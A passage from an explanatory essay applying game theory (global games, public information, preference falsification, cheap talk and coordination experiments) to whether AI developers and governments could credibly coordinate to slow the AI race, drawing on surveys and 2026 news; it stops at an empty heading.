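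In Rubinstein's game, A knows the truth and B has to rely on messages. More realistically, each developer would make its own estimate of the danger, and the estimates would differ a little. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies such situations, called global games.

Let *d* be the danger of racing. Suppose a developer that races gets 5 − *d* if its rival paces and 4 − *d* if its rival also races, while one that paces still gets 4 if its rival paces and 0 if its rival races. When *d* is 2, these are the payoffs in the 4/3/2/0 table. Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by racing if *d* is below 1 and by pacing if *d* is above 4. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt if everyone knows *d*.

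Suppose each developer's estimate contains a small error, and A's estimate is just above 1. A thinks B's estimate is about as likely to be below its own as above it, and B will race if its estimate is below 1. If the chance that B paces is one-half, pacing is worth 2 to A and racing is worth almost 3.5, so A races too. A developer with a slightly higher estimate can predict this, so it also races, and the argument continues upward until it reaches a danger of 2.5, where racing and pacing are equally good at even odds. A parallel argument starts at dangers above 4, where developers would pace whatever happened, and works down to the same point. A developer therefore races if its estimate is below 2.5 and paces if it is above.

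At a danger of 2, then, both developers race, even though both know the danger almost exactly. If it were common knowledge, they could pace together and do better. Making their estimates more accurate doesn't help as long as some private error remains. In games like this with two players, each takes the action that would be best if the other were equally likely to do either, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) explains. A developer therefore races if it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival will pace before pacing itself. But if the danger is between 2.5 and 4, the same private errors help, because they rule out racing as an equilibrium.

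With more developers, the danger has to be greater before they pace. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that a player at the switching point treats every possible number of cooperating rivals as equally likely. If there are five developers and a single racer spoils pacing for the rest, a developer at that point puts the chance that all four rivals will pace at only one in five. The switching point rises from 2.5 to 3.4.

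These results depend on the developers' estimates being linked, so that a developer whose estimate is near the switching point expects its rivals' estimates to be near it too. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider players who each have an independent chance of a private reason not to cooperate. A developer might be short of money, for instance. In that case, with the original payoffs and four rivals, pacing can survive as long as each rival has less than about a 9.6% chance of having such a reason. AI companies probably face both kinds of uncertainty, since they study similar systems but have different finances.

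Public information can make pacing possible again at a danger of 2. Morris and Shin (2002) note that private estimates leave only one equilibrium when they are accurate enough compared with public information, so a sufficiently accurate public assessment can restore both. At a danger of 3, though, the same assessment would make it possible again for both developers to race.

### The extra weight of public information

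Morris and Shin's 2002 model concerns many people who each want their actions to fit the facts and to match what others do. They all see the same public signal, and each also has a private one. Suppose a published report puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10%, a company's own research puts it at 30%, and the two are equally reliable. The company's best estimate is 20%. The other companies have read the report but haven't seen this company's research, so the company expects their average estimate to be 15%. It expects them to expect an average of 12.5%, and each further level of expectation is closer to the report's 10%.

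A company that cares about matching the others therefore gives the report more weight than its accuracy justifies. If it cares three times as much about matching as about being right, it gives the report 80% of the weight instead of 50%. It then acts as if the risk were 14%, although it believes the risk is 20%. This is rational because the report is a better guide to what the others will do than the company's own information.

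The extra weight also makes a mistake in the report more harmful. Errors in private research tend to cancel out across companies, but an error in the report shifts them all in the same direction. If the report's figure is 20 percentage points too low, the companies act on average as if the risk were 16 points lower than it is. If they gave the report 50% of the weight, the error would be 10 points. Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to pay for their own research when they rely on it so little, which would leave fewer companies able to notice the mistake.

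Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts that people give public information extra weight but disputes the suggestion that it is often harmful. He shows that in this model, making public information more accurate does harm only if it is more than eight times as noisy as private information. If the two are equally accurate, people do better with the public signal than without it, and with the weights above, their average squared error is 32% smaller.

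Svensson was writing about central banks, which he argues know at least as much about the economy as any private firm. People outside an AI company may know far less about its unreleased systems than its staff do. His argument is therefore more reassuring about public statements based on evidence from inside the companies than about those based on outsiders' guesses.

### The objection that nobody reasons this way

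Few people would follow Rubinstein's argument through a hundred messages, and those who didn't might do better. *Contra Common Knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about another game, in which two players each name a number and gain by going slightly below the other. Ordinary people usually end up with more than perfect reasoners, who follow the logic of undercutting until they get nothing.

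The same could happen with private messages between developers. Suppose A assumes that B will pace once it has received A's first message. A will then pace as soon as B's confirmation arrives, and the two may end up pacing together. But this works only if B doesn't think one step further. If B gets no answer to its confirmation, it can work out that the confirmation more likely than not got lost, in which case A is racing. A company that could lose its position by pacing alone has good reason to think that far ahead. Experiments can show how many steps people actually take.

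Limited reasoning is less of a problem for public announcements, because people can recognize a public event directly. Someone who hears an announcement in a crowded room also sees everyone else hearing it, and doesn't need to work out what the tenth person thinks the ninth person thinks. In *Three views of common knowledge*, Barwise (2016, reprinted from 1988) distinguishes this "shared environment" view from the view that common knowledge is an endless series of levels. He finds that the two are not equivalent and that the shared environment has its own part in explaining how people use common knowledge. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte (2011) builds on Lewis to define common knowledge for people with limited minds, and shows that this definition is equivalent to a probabilistic form of common belief.

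A company that wants to create common belief among its rivals therefore has to let them see one another receive the message. If it writes to them separately, each may read the letter without knowing whether the others have.

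## How private doubts about racing stay hidden

In the models above, developers are unsure of each other because messages get lost or because their estimates differ slightly. People can also misjudge each other because those with doubts keep quiet. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. In an AI company, this would mean that most researchers wanted a slower race but each thought she was in the minority.

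A mistake like this could keep a race going. Suppose 80% of developers would pace if they trusted their rivals, but each developer thinks only 50% would. That is below the two-thirds threshold in the original payoff table, so they all race. If the true figure became common knowledge, they could pace.

### Why people hide what they think

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out a theory of concealed opinion to explain why revolutions surprise people. A person's private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the one she expresses. Preference falsification means expressing a preference that differs from the private one. If *x* is her private preference and *y* her public one, she chooses the *y* that gives her the most of

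$$R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

*R* is what she gains or loses in reputation, and it improves as more people publicly take the same side. *N* is the value she places on her integrity, and it falls as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula leaves out her hopes for society because one voice among many has almost no effect on the outcome. This assumption fits one employee among thousands, but not a chief executive, whose words might change what a rival does.

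Anyone who judges opinion by what people say will then overestimate support for the way things are. People who hide their own views make this mistake too, because they can't see that others are hiding theirs. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

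### Ten employees and their thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. Suppose ten employees of an AI company privately want a slower race, and each will say so once a certain number of others have. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first employee speaks unprompted, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken.

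Now suppose the second employee is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first employee speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would conclude that one person in ten is worried, although the two groups have almost the same opinions and courage.

| Thresholds | What else happens | Employees who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 9 | Nothing | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | Nothing | 1 |
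| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | A former employee speaks too | 10 |
| 0, then 12 for each of the rest | A former employee speaks too | 1 |

In the third row, the former employee brings the number of speakers to two. That is enough for the two employees with a threshold of 2 to speak, which makes four speakers, and the rest follow. In the last row, the thresholds are higher than the number of people who could ever speak, so no disclosure helps. The employees' circumstances would have to change first, for example by speaking out becoming less risky.

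In Kuran's model, people respond to the support they expect as well as the support they have seen. A credible report that many others share a view can therefore have the same effect as another person openly expressing it. In one of his examples, the opposition has no open supporters, but if people came to expect that more than 20% would support it, everyone would end up doing so. In another, expected support would have to exceed 50%, and actual support would then settle at 80%. In a third, no change in expectations could start a revolution.

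These large shifts should be uncommon. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse*, a computer simulation of Kuran's theory, finds that cascades are rare but sweeping, and that their likelihood depends on how much people know about others' views. Macy and Evtushenko list events that researchers have tried to explain with related ideas, including the fall of the Soviet Union, failed share offerings and the booing of speakers. Such events are easier to explain afterward, when people have revealed their thresholds by acting.

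The theory also implies that it is hard to judge how worried AI researchers are from how much they say. In another of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population is as strongly opposed to the government as anyone can be, yet nobody says so publicly. If more researchers speak out in one year than the year before, they may have become more worried or less afraid to speak.

### A field test in Saudi Arabia

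In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested what people do when they learn what others really think. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the 29 others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three-quarters underestimated the number.

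The researchers next showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figures for their session. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. The information raised sign-ups from 23% to 32%, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated support.

| Outcome | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
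| Husband signs his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife has interviewed for one, 3–5 months later | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chooses an outside job over one at home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turns up for the outside job | 15% | 26% |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment with about 300 women looking for work as survey interviewers. A survey company offered them a day's work either from home or, for 20% more pay, in shopping malls. The company told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

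The study did not find a significant increase in the number of wives with jobs, but it was too small to detect one reliably. The men's answers seemed sincere rather than polite. In the national survey, the researchers asked half of the respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell what a given man thought about women having jobs. Support measured this way was 80%, almost the same as when they asked directly.

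Much of the error probably comes from people not discussing the subject. In another survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives judged others' views quite accurately, while men who rarely did were far off.

A man who guessed 70% guessed too low but still knew that he was in the majority, so his error was not pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. Misperceptions may also be confined to a particular question. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the original finding but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. Similarly, AI researchers might underestimate how many colleagues find the race too fast but correctly estimate how many would accept the downsides of slowing it.

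The experiment is better evidence about whether employees will speak than about whether companies will slow down. A Saudi husband can sign his wife up whatever his neighbors do, so if he fears only their disapproval, learning that they approve is enough. But a developer that slows down alone loses its position even if every rival approves. Each man also saw the figures privately, without knowing which of the others had seen them, so the researchers corrected the men's beliefs about each other's views without creating common knowledge.

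### What surveys show about AI

Most Americans openly tell pollsters that AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. In late September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too quickly, politicians of either party who support a slower pace can expect most of their own voters to agree.

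These polls measured people's own opinions, not their estimates of other people's. They also didn't ask whether the US should slow down if China did not, which is the choice American politicians think they face.

There is much less evidence about the people who build AI. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues polled 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and found overwhelming support for practices such as outside audits and testing for dangerous capabilities. That early survey covered safety practices, not pace. In July 2026, 1,171 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the wish for an option to slow down is not confined to a few dissidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" to see so many staff from different companies agree. But the signatories chose to sign, so the letter cannot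 show what share of their colleagues agree.

No published survey seems to have asked AI developers to estimate how many of their colleagues, or their counterparts at rival companies, want a slower pace. Without such a survey, nobody can tell pluralistic ignorance from ordinary disagreement. If 40% of researchers want a slower pace and everyone guesses 40%, there is no misperception for a public statement to correct.

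The Saudi study would be a good model for a survey of AI company staff. An independent group could ask staff at several companies whether they would support a slower pace if rivals slowed equally, then pay them for accurate guesses about how others had answered. The list method would protect employees who feared that their employer might identify them. If staff underestimated how many others supported slowing, publishing the results to all the companies at once would correct the mistake and let each company see that the others had learned the results too.

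### Why company staff might keep quiet

Some people stay silent for fear of looking naive or extreme. In a 2023 forum post, Connor Leahy, an AI executive who campaigns for a halt to AGI development, and a co-author named Gabe wrote that they had often met people who thought a halt would be good but impossible. These people believed that calling for one would make others take them less seriously on more modest proposals. Some safety researchers also kept quiet to preserve their ties with the companies they hoped to influence. Many company leaders, the two wrote, would say in private that AGI progress should stop in a saner world, but would not say so in public because doing so would hurt their ability to race.

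These recollections come from two campaigners who wanted more people to speak up. Several readers objected to the campaigners calling such silence lying. One commenter asked whether most people at the companies believed that all progress should stop. Perhaps they said nothing because they disagreed, in which case the campaigners were treating honest disagreement as dishonesty.

Money and contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Even without such a clause, an employee who holds shares in her company has a stake in its growth and its reputation with investors.

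Losing a job has more serious consequences for some employees than for others. A foreign worker in the US on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, generally has at most 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. It isn't clear how often this keeps AI researchers quiet. At least one signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, mentioned being a foreign national in a public comment supporting the letter.

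Loyalty also keeps doubts private, since people are reluctant to embarrass colleagues they respect, but it doesn't always silence them. In September 2026, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Hubinger spoke without resigning, so at least a senior researcher could be candid about the danger while still working at Anthropic.

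People can also feel pressure to hide their support for racing. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made signing safer for their staff but may also have made objecting less comfortable. In Kuran's model, people hide unpopular opinions whatever those opinions are, so an employee who wants to race might sign a letter that her boss has signed. That is another reason to prefer an anonymous survey to a count of signatures.

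### If developers wanted restraint, why did they not lobby for it?

Developers who privately wanted everyone to slow down could have kept racing while lobbying for laws that would slow everyone down. Critics of the idea that competition traps unwilling developers have argued that this lobbying did not happen, and conclude that the developers did not want restraint.

Whether developers would support a law requiring restraint is a good test of whether they privately want it, because the test doesn't depend on trust. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so each should welcome a law that enforces restraint on both. If developers don't want such a law, the natural explanation is that they prefer racing together to pacing together, as companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is low. In that case, they would have no hidden wish for restraint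 that a public statement could reveal.

But a company that lobbies for a general slowdown bears the cost alone, while its rivals share the benefit. In the original table, moving from mutual racing to mutual pacing is worth 2 to each of the two developers. Suppose lobbying costs a developer 0.5, and the chance of a binding law is 10% if one lobbies and 60% if both do. Lobbying alone brings an expected gain of 0.2, which doesn't cover the cost. If both lobby, each gains 1.2 before costs, and a developer that dropped out to save 0.5 would lose 1.0. So lobbying is a stag hunt too. Each developer will lobby only if it is at least 37.5% confident that the other will, so two developers who want the law may both stay silent.

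Whether a call for a pause succeeds also depends on the government. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not pause. A company that expects this answer has little reason to spend money and use up goodwill asking for a pause, especially when critics such as David Sacks treat its appeals as an attempt to capture regulators.

This reply can explain why a company doesn't lobby for restraint, but not why it would lobby against it. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company could want a worldwide slowdown and still dislike a state law that binds it but not its foreign rivals. But audits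 also let companies check on one another, so a company that wanted restraint and feared its rivals would cheat would have a reason to support them.

By 2026, at least one developer had asked the government for collective restraint. In July, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had helped word the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. This only somewhat weakens the objection that developers never ask for restraint, because a private conversation carries little risk and outsiders cannot check what he asked for. The letter called for tools for slowing down but did not call for a limit on anyone's speed.

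Lobbying is also better evidence of what a company's management wants than of what its staff want. Most of OpenAI's researchers could favor mandatory audits while its lobbyists opposed them, and those researchers might not know they were in the majority.

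## When a costless promise to slow down should be believed

A chief executive can tell her rivals "we will pace if you do" without giving anything up, and nobody can hold her to it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. They can sometimes be credible, because the listener's response can help or hurt the speaker, which may give the speaker a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such messages are worthless and the view that people who can talk will always reach the outcome that suits them best.

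### Two tests for a stated intention

In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two colleagues, a man and a woman, want to eat together but are leaving work in separate cars. She tells him which restaurant she is going to. If she thinks he believes her, she will want to go there, because she expects to find him there. Her message is therefore self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. It is also self-signaling, because she would want him to believe it only if it were true; if he believed a false message, he would go to the wrong restaurant and she would eat alone.

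A listener could still ignore every message, and then the speaker would have no reason to prefer one message to another. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, but Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave that way. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

Suppose developer A promises to pace, with the payoffs in the original table: 4 if both pace, 3 for racing against a pacer, 2 if both race and 0 for pacing alone. If B believes the promise, B paces, and A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because a developer that has already decided to race also gains if its rival believes the promise. If racing against a pacer were worth 5 instead of 3, the promise would fail both tests, because A would break it even if B believed it.

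"We will pace if you do" closely resembles an offer that Farrell and Rabin discuss, in which one of two companies that dominate a market tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They take this to mean that each company will hold back until the other cheats, and then compete freely from then on. The offer is self-committing if both companies care enough about future profits, but it isn't self-signaling, because a company that cheats still profits until the other reacts.

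They add that the offer would become self-signaling if a developer that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated. In the original table, a developer gains 1, once, from a false promise. Suppose that after the lie is exposed, the developer's payoff falls by 0.5 in every later round because it has lost staff, customers or goodwill. Lying then leaves it worse off overall if it expects more than two later rounds.

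### Aumann's objection

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that a promise that is not self-signaling conveys no information. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, quote his reasoning, which also applies to the two developers. Suppose A and B have agreed to pace, and A is deciding whether to do so. If B does not trust the agreement, B will race and would like A to pace, because B then gets 3 instead of 2. If B does trust it, B will pace and would still like A to pace, because B then gets 4 instead of 0. B therefore had a reason to make the agreement whatever it was planning, so A learns nothing about B's plans from the agreement and should do whatever it would have done without one. If A was only 60% confident beforehand that B would pace, A races.

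Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, point out that a speaker who expects the listener to ignore a promise may make it anyway and then break it. This can happen even if the speaker prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Suppose developer A has this preference but thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will believe its promise and pace. A's expected payoff is then 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so A will race. A will still promise to pace, because the promise is costless and might persuade B to hold back.

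Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that being self-committing was enough. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), he found Aumann's criticism compelling if the speaker decides what to do before choosing its words, but much less clear if the words come first. The paper's laboratory test suggested that the order does matter. On that view, a promise from a company that has already scheduled its next large training run deserves less trust than one from a company whose plans are still open.

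### When a racer has no reason to lie

The objection applies only if a party that refuses to cooperate gains from the other's cooperation. In Baliga and Morris's main example, two firms each consider an investment that costs 90 and returns 100. The return comes only if both invest. The first firm has a one-in-five chance of facing a cost of 110 instead, in which case it will never invest. The second firm therefore expects to lose 10 by investing (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90), so neither firm invests.

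Now suppose the first firm can speak, and each firm's investment has a small side effect on the other. If the side effect is a loss of 1, a high-cost firm does not want the second firm to invest, so it admits its high cost. Only a low-cost firm promises to invest, and the second firm can believe it. If the side effect is a gain of 1, a high-cost firm makes the same promise as a low-cost one, and the second firm learns nothing from it. Joint investment is then impossible, even though the gain makes it slightly more attractive.

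The same holds for AI developers. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A would pace if it trusted B, and a 40% chance that A will race whatever happens. B needs to be two-thirds confident to pace, so it races. If a determined racer gains nothing from B's restraint, it has no reason to promise, so B can trust a promise and both can pace. If a racer does gain from B's restraint, it promises too, so B's confidence stays at 60% and B still races.

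Companies that compete for customers gain when a rival slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the coordination problem comes from this rivalry, so whenever companies need reassurance from each other, they also have a reason to give false reassurance.

Governments that compete for military advantage are in the same position. With the illustrative values used earlier for RAND's model, a country that accelerates is 2 points better off if its rival holds back, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. A developer that builds on a rival's published models might be an exception. It could lose if the rival slowed down, so it would have less reason to encourage that with a false promise.

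### Reasons to listen anyway

Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to bring two hunters to the stag. A promise does not have to prove anything to be useful. It only has to raise the listener's confidence past the threshold. If one determined racer in four would refuse to make a false promise, B's confidence on hearing a promise would rise from 60% to

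$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75} = \frac{2}{3}$$

which is just enough for B to pace. A refusal would also be informative, because only a racer would refuse.

People tell the truth surprisingly often when lying would pay more. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but they could compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and they were about as honest when the stakes were up to 500 times higher. The paper's own experiments suggest that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

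These people were reporting alone, with no rival to outwit. So many people may handle a company's announcement that none of them feels personally responsible for a lie. This probably weakens the wish to be honest more than the wish to be seen as honest, but the wish to be seen as honest has an effect only if outsiders can find out whether the company kept its word.

In *Language, Meaning, and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull argue that a very weak preference for honesty can matter in the long run. Suppose everyone in a large population races, and people prefer to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. Nobody then has a reason to say "I will pace," so the phrase falls out of use. A few newcomers can use it to recognize each other, pace together and do better than the rest, and the practice spreads. But Heller (2014), in a comment on the paper, shows that the result comes from an abrupt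 jump in the model's preferences rather than from small costs of lying. The process also needs a large population that plays repeatedly, while the AI race has only a handful of leading companies.

### An exchange of promises

Two sides can learn more when both speak than when only one does. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. Suppose a government loses 10 if only its rival builds, and gains 0.1, before costs, if only it builds. Each government knows only its own cost of building, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 8. If governments were certain their rivals would not build, only the 1.25% with costs below 0.1 would build. But the risk of facing one of them makes building worthwhile for governments with slightly higher costs, which raises the share that build to 2.8%, then 4.7%, and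 so on until every government builds.

Talk can stop an arms race even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, both governments announce at the same time whether they are a "hawk" or a "dove." If both say hawk, neither builds. If they say different things, both build. If both say dove, most governments keep their word, but some build anyway.

Governments with fairly low costs say "hawk" because they most want to match their rival, and a government that says "hawk" always knows what its rival will do next. Those with the lowest costs say "dove" and then build. Those with higher costs say "dove" and mean it. They can trust others that say "dove" because the governments most likely to build out of nervousness have identified themselves as hawks.

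With the numbers above, the formulas imply that 78% of governments are sincere doves, 15% are insincere doves and 7% are hawks. The chance that neither side builds rises from zero to about 62%. If the gain from building alone were 0.01 instead of 0.1, that chance would be about 85%. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that talk does not help when moving first brings a large advantage, and people who expect superintelligence to be decisive would say this applies to AI.

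Three historical examples show how hard it is to recognize a sincere dove. In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, and Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect it. British leaders worried that they could not easily measure his strength, but thought the risk of trusting him was worth taking. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty in 1963.

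*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a longer conversation can achieve more than a single message can, even when only one side has private information. Regular meetings between developers might therefore achieve more than a single announcement.

Sincere developers may still disagree about terms. A leader might want everyone to slow down at once, while a follower might want to catch up first. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, finds that talk can achieve only partial coordination if there is even a little conflict. Beijing responded angrily to Amodei's proposal to slow down while restricting chip sales to China, which shows how quickly a shared wish for safety can turn into an argument about who should give up what.

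Developers also have a reason to exaggerate the danger if doing so makes rivals slow down. Farrell and Rabin describe a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel showing that vague statements are more believable than precise ones in such cases. Suppose a system's danger score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and its developer wants rivals to think the score is 10 points higher than it is. Rivals can trust a statement that the score is above or below 30, but not an exact figure. They will guess 65 if they hear "above" and 15 if they hear "below." A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, which is halfway between those two guesses, so developers with higher scores prefer to say "above" and those with lower scores prefer "below."

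### What makes a promise costly

A speaker can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for governments to do this. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, or sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops.

The penalty that a developer needs in order to tie its hands depends on the payoff for racing against a pacer.

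| Penalty for breaking the promise | If racing against a pacer is worth 3 | If it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to make the promise worth keeping if the rival believes it | None needed | More than 1 |
| Enough to deter a determined racer from making it | More than 1 | More than 3 |

A large enough penalty can therefore rescue a promise even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that both developers face it.

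Sinking costs, or making an up-front sacrifice to show sincerity, works only in the stag hunt. In the original table, a developer that will keep its word gains 2 from its rival's trust (4 instead of 2), while one that will race gains 1 (3 instead of 2). Only the sincere developer would therefore make a sacrifice worth between 1 and 2, such as postponing a product. If racing against a pacer is worth 5 instead of 3, a racer gains 3 from its rival's trust and would make a bigger sacrifice than a sincere developer would.

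Costly acts can mislead too. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, finds that a state can still bluff by mobilizing troops, which costs money whether or not war follows but also raises the state's chance of winning one. Similarly, a company could delay a training run and use the time to collect more chips for a later race.

A government that breaks its promise may be punished partly by its own public. Fearon (1994) argues in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders who back down in a public confrontation suffer "audience costs," which grow as the confrontation goes on and help each side learn what the other really wants. An autocrat can face such costs too, if powerful insiders can punish him and foreign governments can see this. But audience costs may be rare, because leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them and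 the public often cares more about the policy than about consistency.

Audience costs are also less dependable for promises of restraint than for threats. Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, so a president who promised to slow it down and then raced might lose support. But he might lose more by keeping the promise while China pulled ahead. For audience costs to make his promise believable, voters would have to punish him for breaking it but forgive him for racing if China broke its promise first.

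Typical statements about slowing AI can be ranked roughly by what they would cost a company or government that intended to race.

| Statement, from cheapest to most costly | Cost of making it | Cost of racing afterward |
|---|---|---|
| An employee signs an open letter | Almost none for the company | Almost none, as the company promised nothing |
| A chief executive says she would slow if rivals did | Little | Some embarrassment |
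| Governments sign a general declaration | Little | Little, unless the text is precise enough to show a breach |
| A company publishes a limit and a date | Little at first | Lost trust among staff, customers and regulators |
| A company gives outside evaluators lasting access | Money and some secrecy | Likely exposure |
| A company delays a major training run | Lost revenue and perhaps its lead | None beyond what it has already lost |

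This ranking depends on the details. Signing a statement can be risky for an employee whose managers disapprove, but her signature is better evidence of what she thinks than of what her company will do. A chief executive's call for restraint could even benefit her company, if critics are right that such calls are meant to shape regulation in its favor. Breaking a promise backed by a large contractual penalty might cost a company more than a short delay would.

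Delaying a training run is the hardest signal to fake, but outsiders have to know that the company planned the run, could have gone ahead, and chose to wait. Otherwise, they could mistake a chip shortage or a technical problem for a deliberate delay. A company can also end a delay whenever it likes, so a rival learns more about the company's future pace from a step that is hard to reverse, such as giving up computing capacity it would need to race.

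## What coordination experiments show about talk and public announcements

Theory cannot settle whether developers would believe a costless promise to slow down, because the same promise can work if people expect it to and fail if they don't. Economists and psychologists have therefore studied similar situations in experiments, typically by having students play a game for money and varying whether the players can send messages and who receives them. The participants don't run AI companies, but one of the games has exactly the structure of the original stag hunt table.

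### How groups fail without talk

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested a stag hunt with many players. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 in every round, without talking. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of her own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

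If effort stands for caution, the game is like an AI race in which the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. No student gains by choosing a lower effort than the rest, so everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium and the best outcome for every student.

The students did not reach it. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that their choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% had dropped to the lowest effort.

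Group size explains much of this. Suppose a student is choosing between 1 and 7 and expects each of the others to pick one of those two numbers. By choosing 7 instead of 1, she gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. She should choose 7 only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that all of them will. With 15 others choosing independently, she has to be more than 95% sure that each one will choose 7. With four others, she has to be 84% sure of each, and with a single partner, 50% is enough.

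Pairs did much better than large groups. When the same two students kept playing together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Efforts drifted without a clear trend when partners changed every round, so expecting to meet the same partner again seems to have mattered. The leading AI developers are few and will keep meeting each other, which makes them more like the fixed pairs than like a group of 16.

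Past success did not keep groups coordinating once the incentives changed. When the researchers removed the cost of effort, 96% of the students were choosing 7, the highest effort, by the fifth round. After the researchers restored the cost, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. AI developers who cooperate on safety while they give up little to do so could similarly stop once they have to give up a lot.

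Later experimenters did get large groups to coordinate without talking, by starting with a small group and adding members slowly. The newcomers could see that the group had done well. An agreement to pace AI development might also be easier to start between two or three leading developers than among all of them at once.

### Promises between two players

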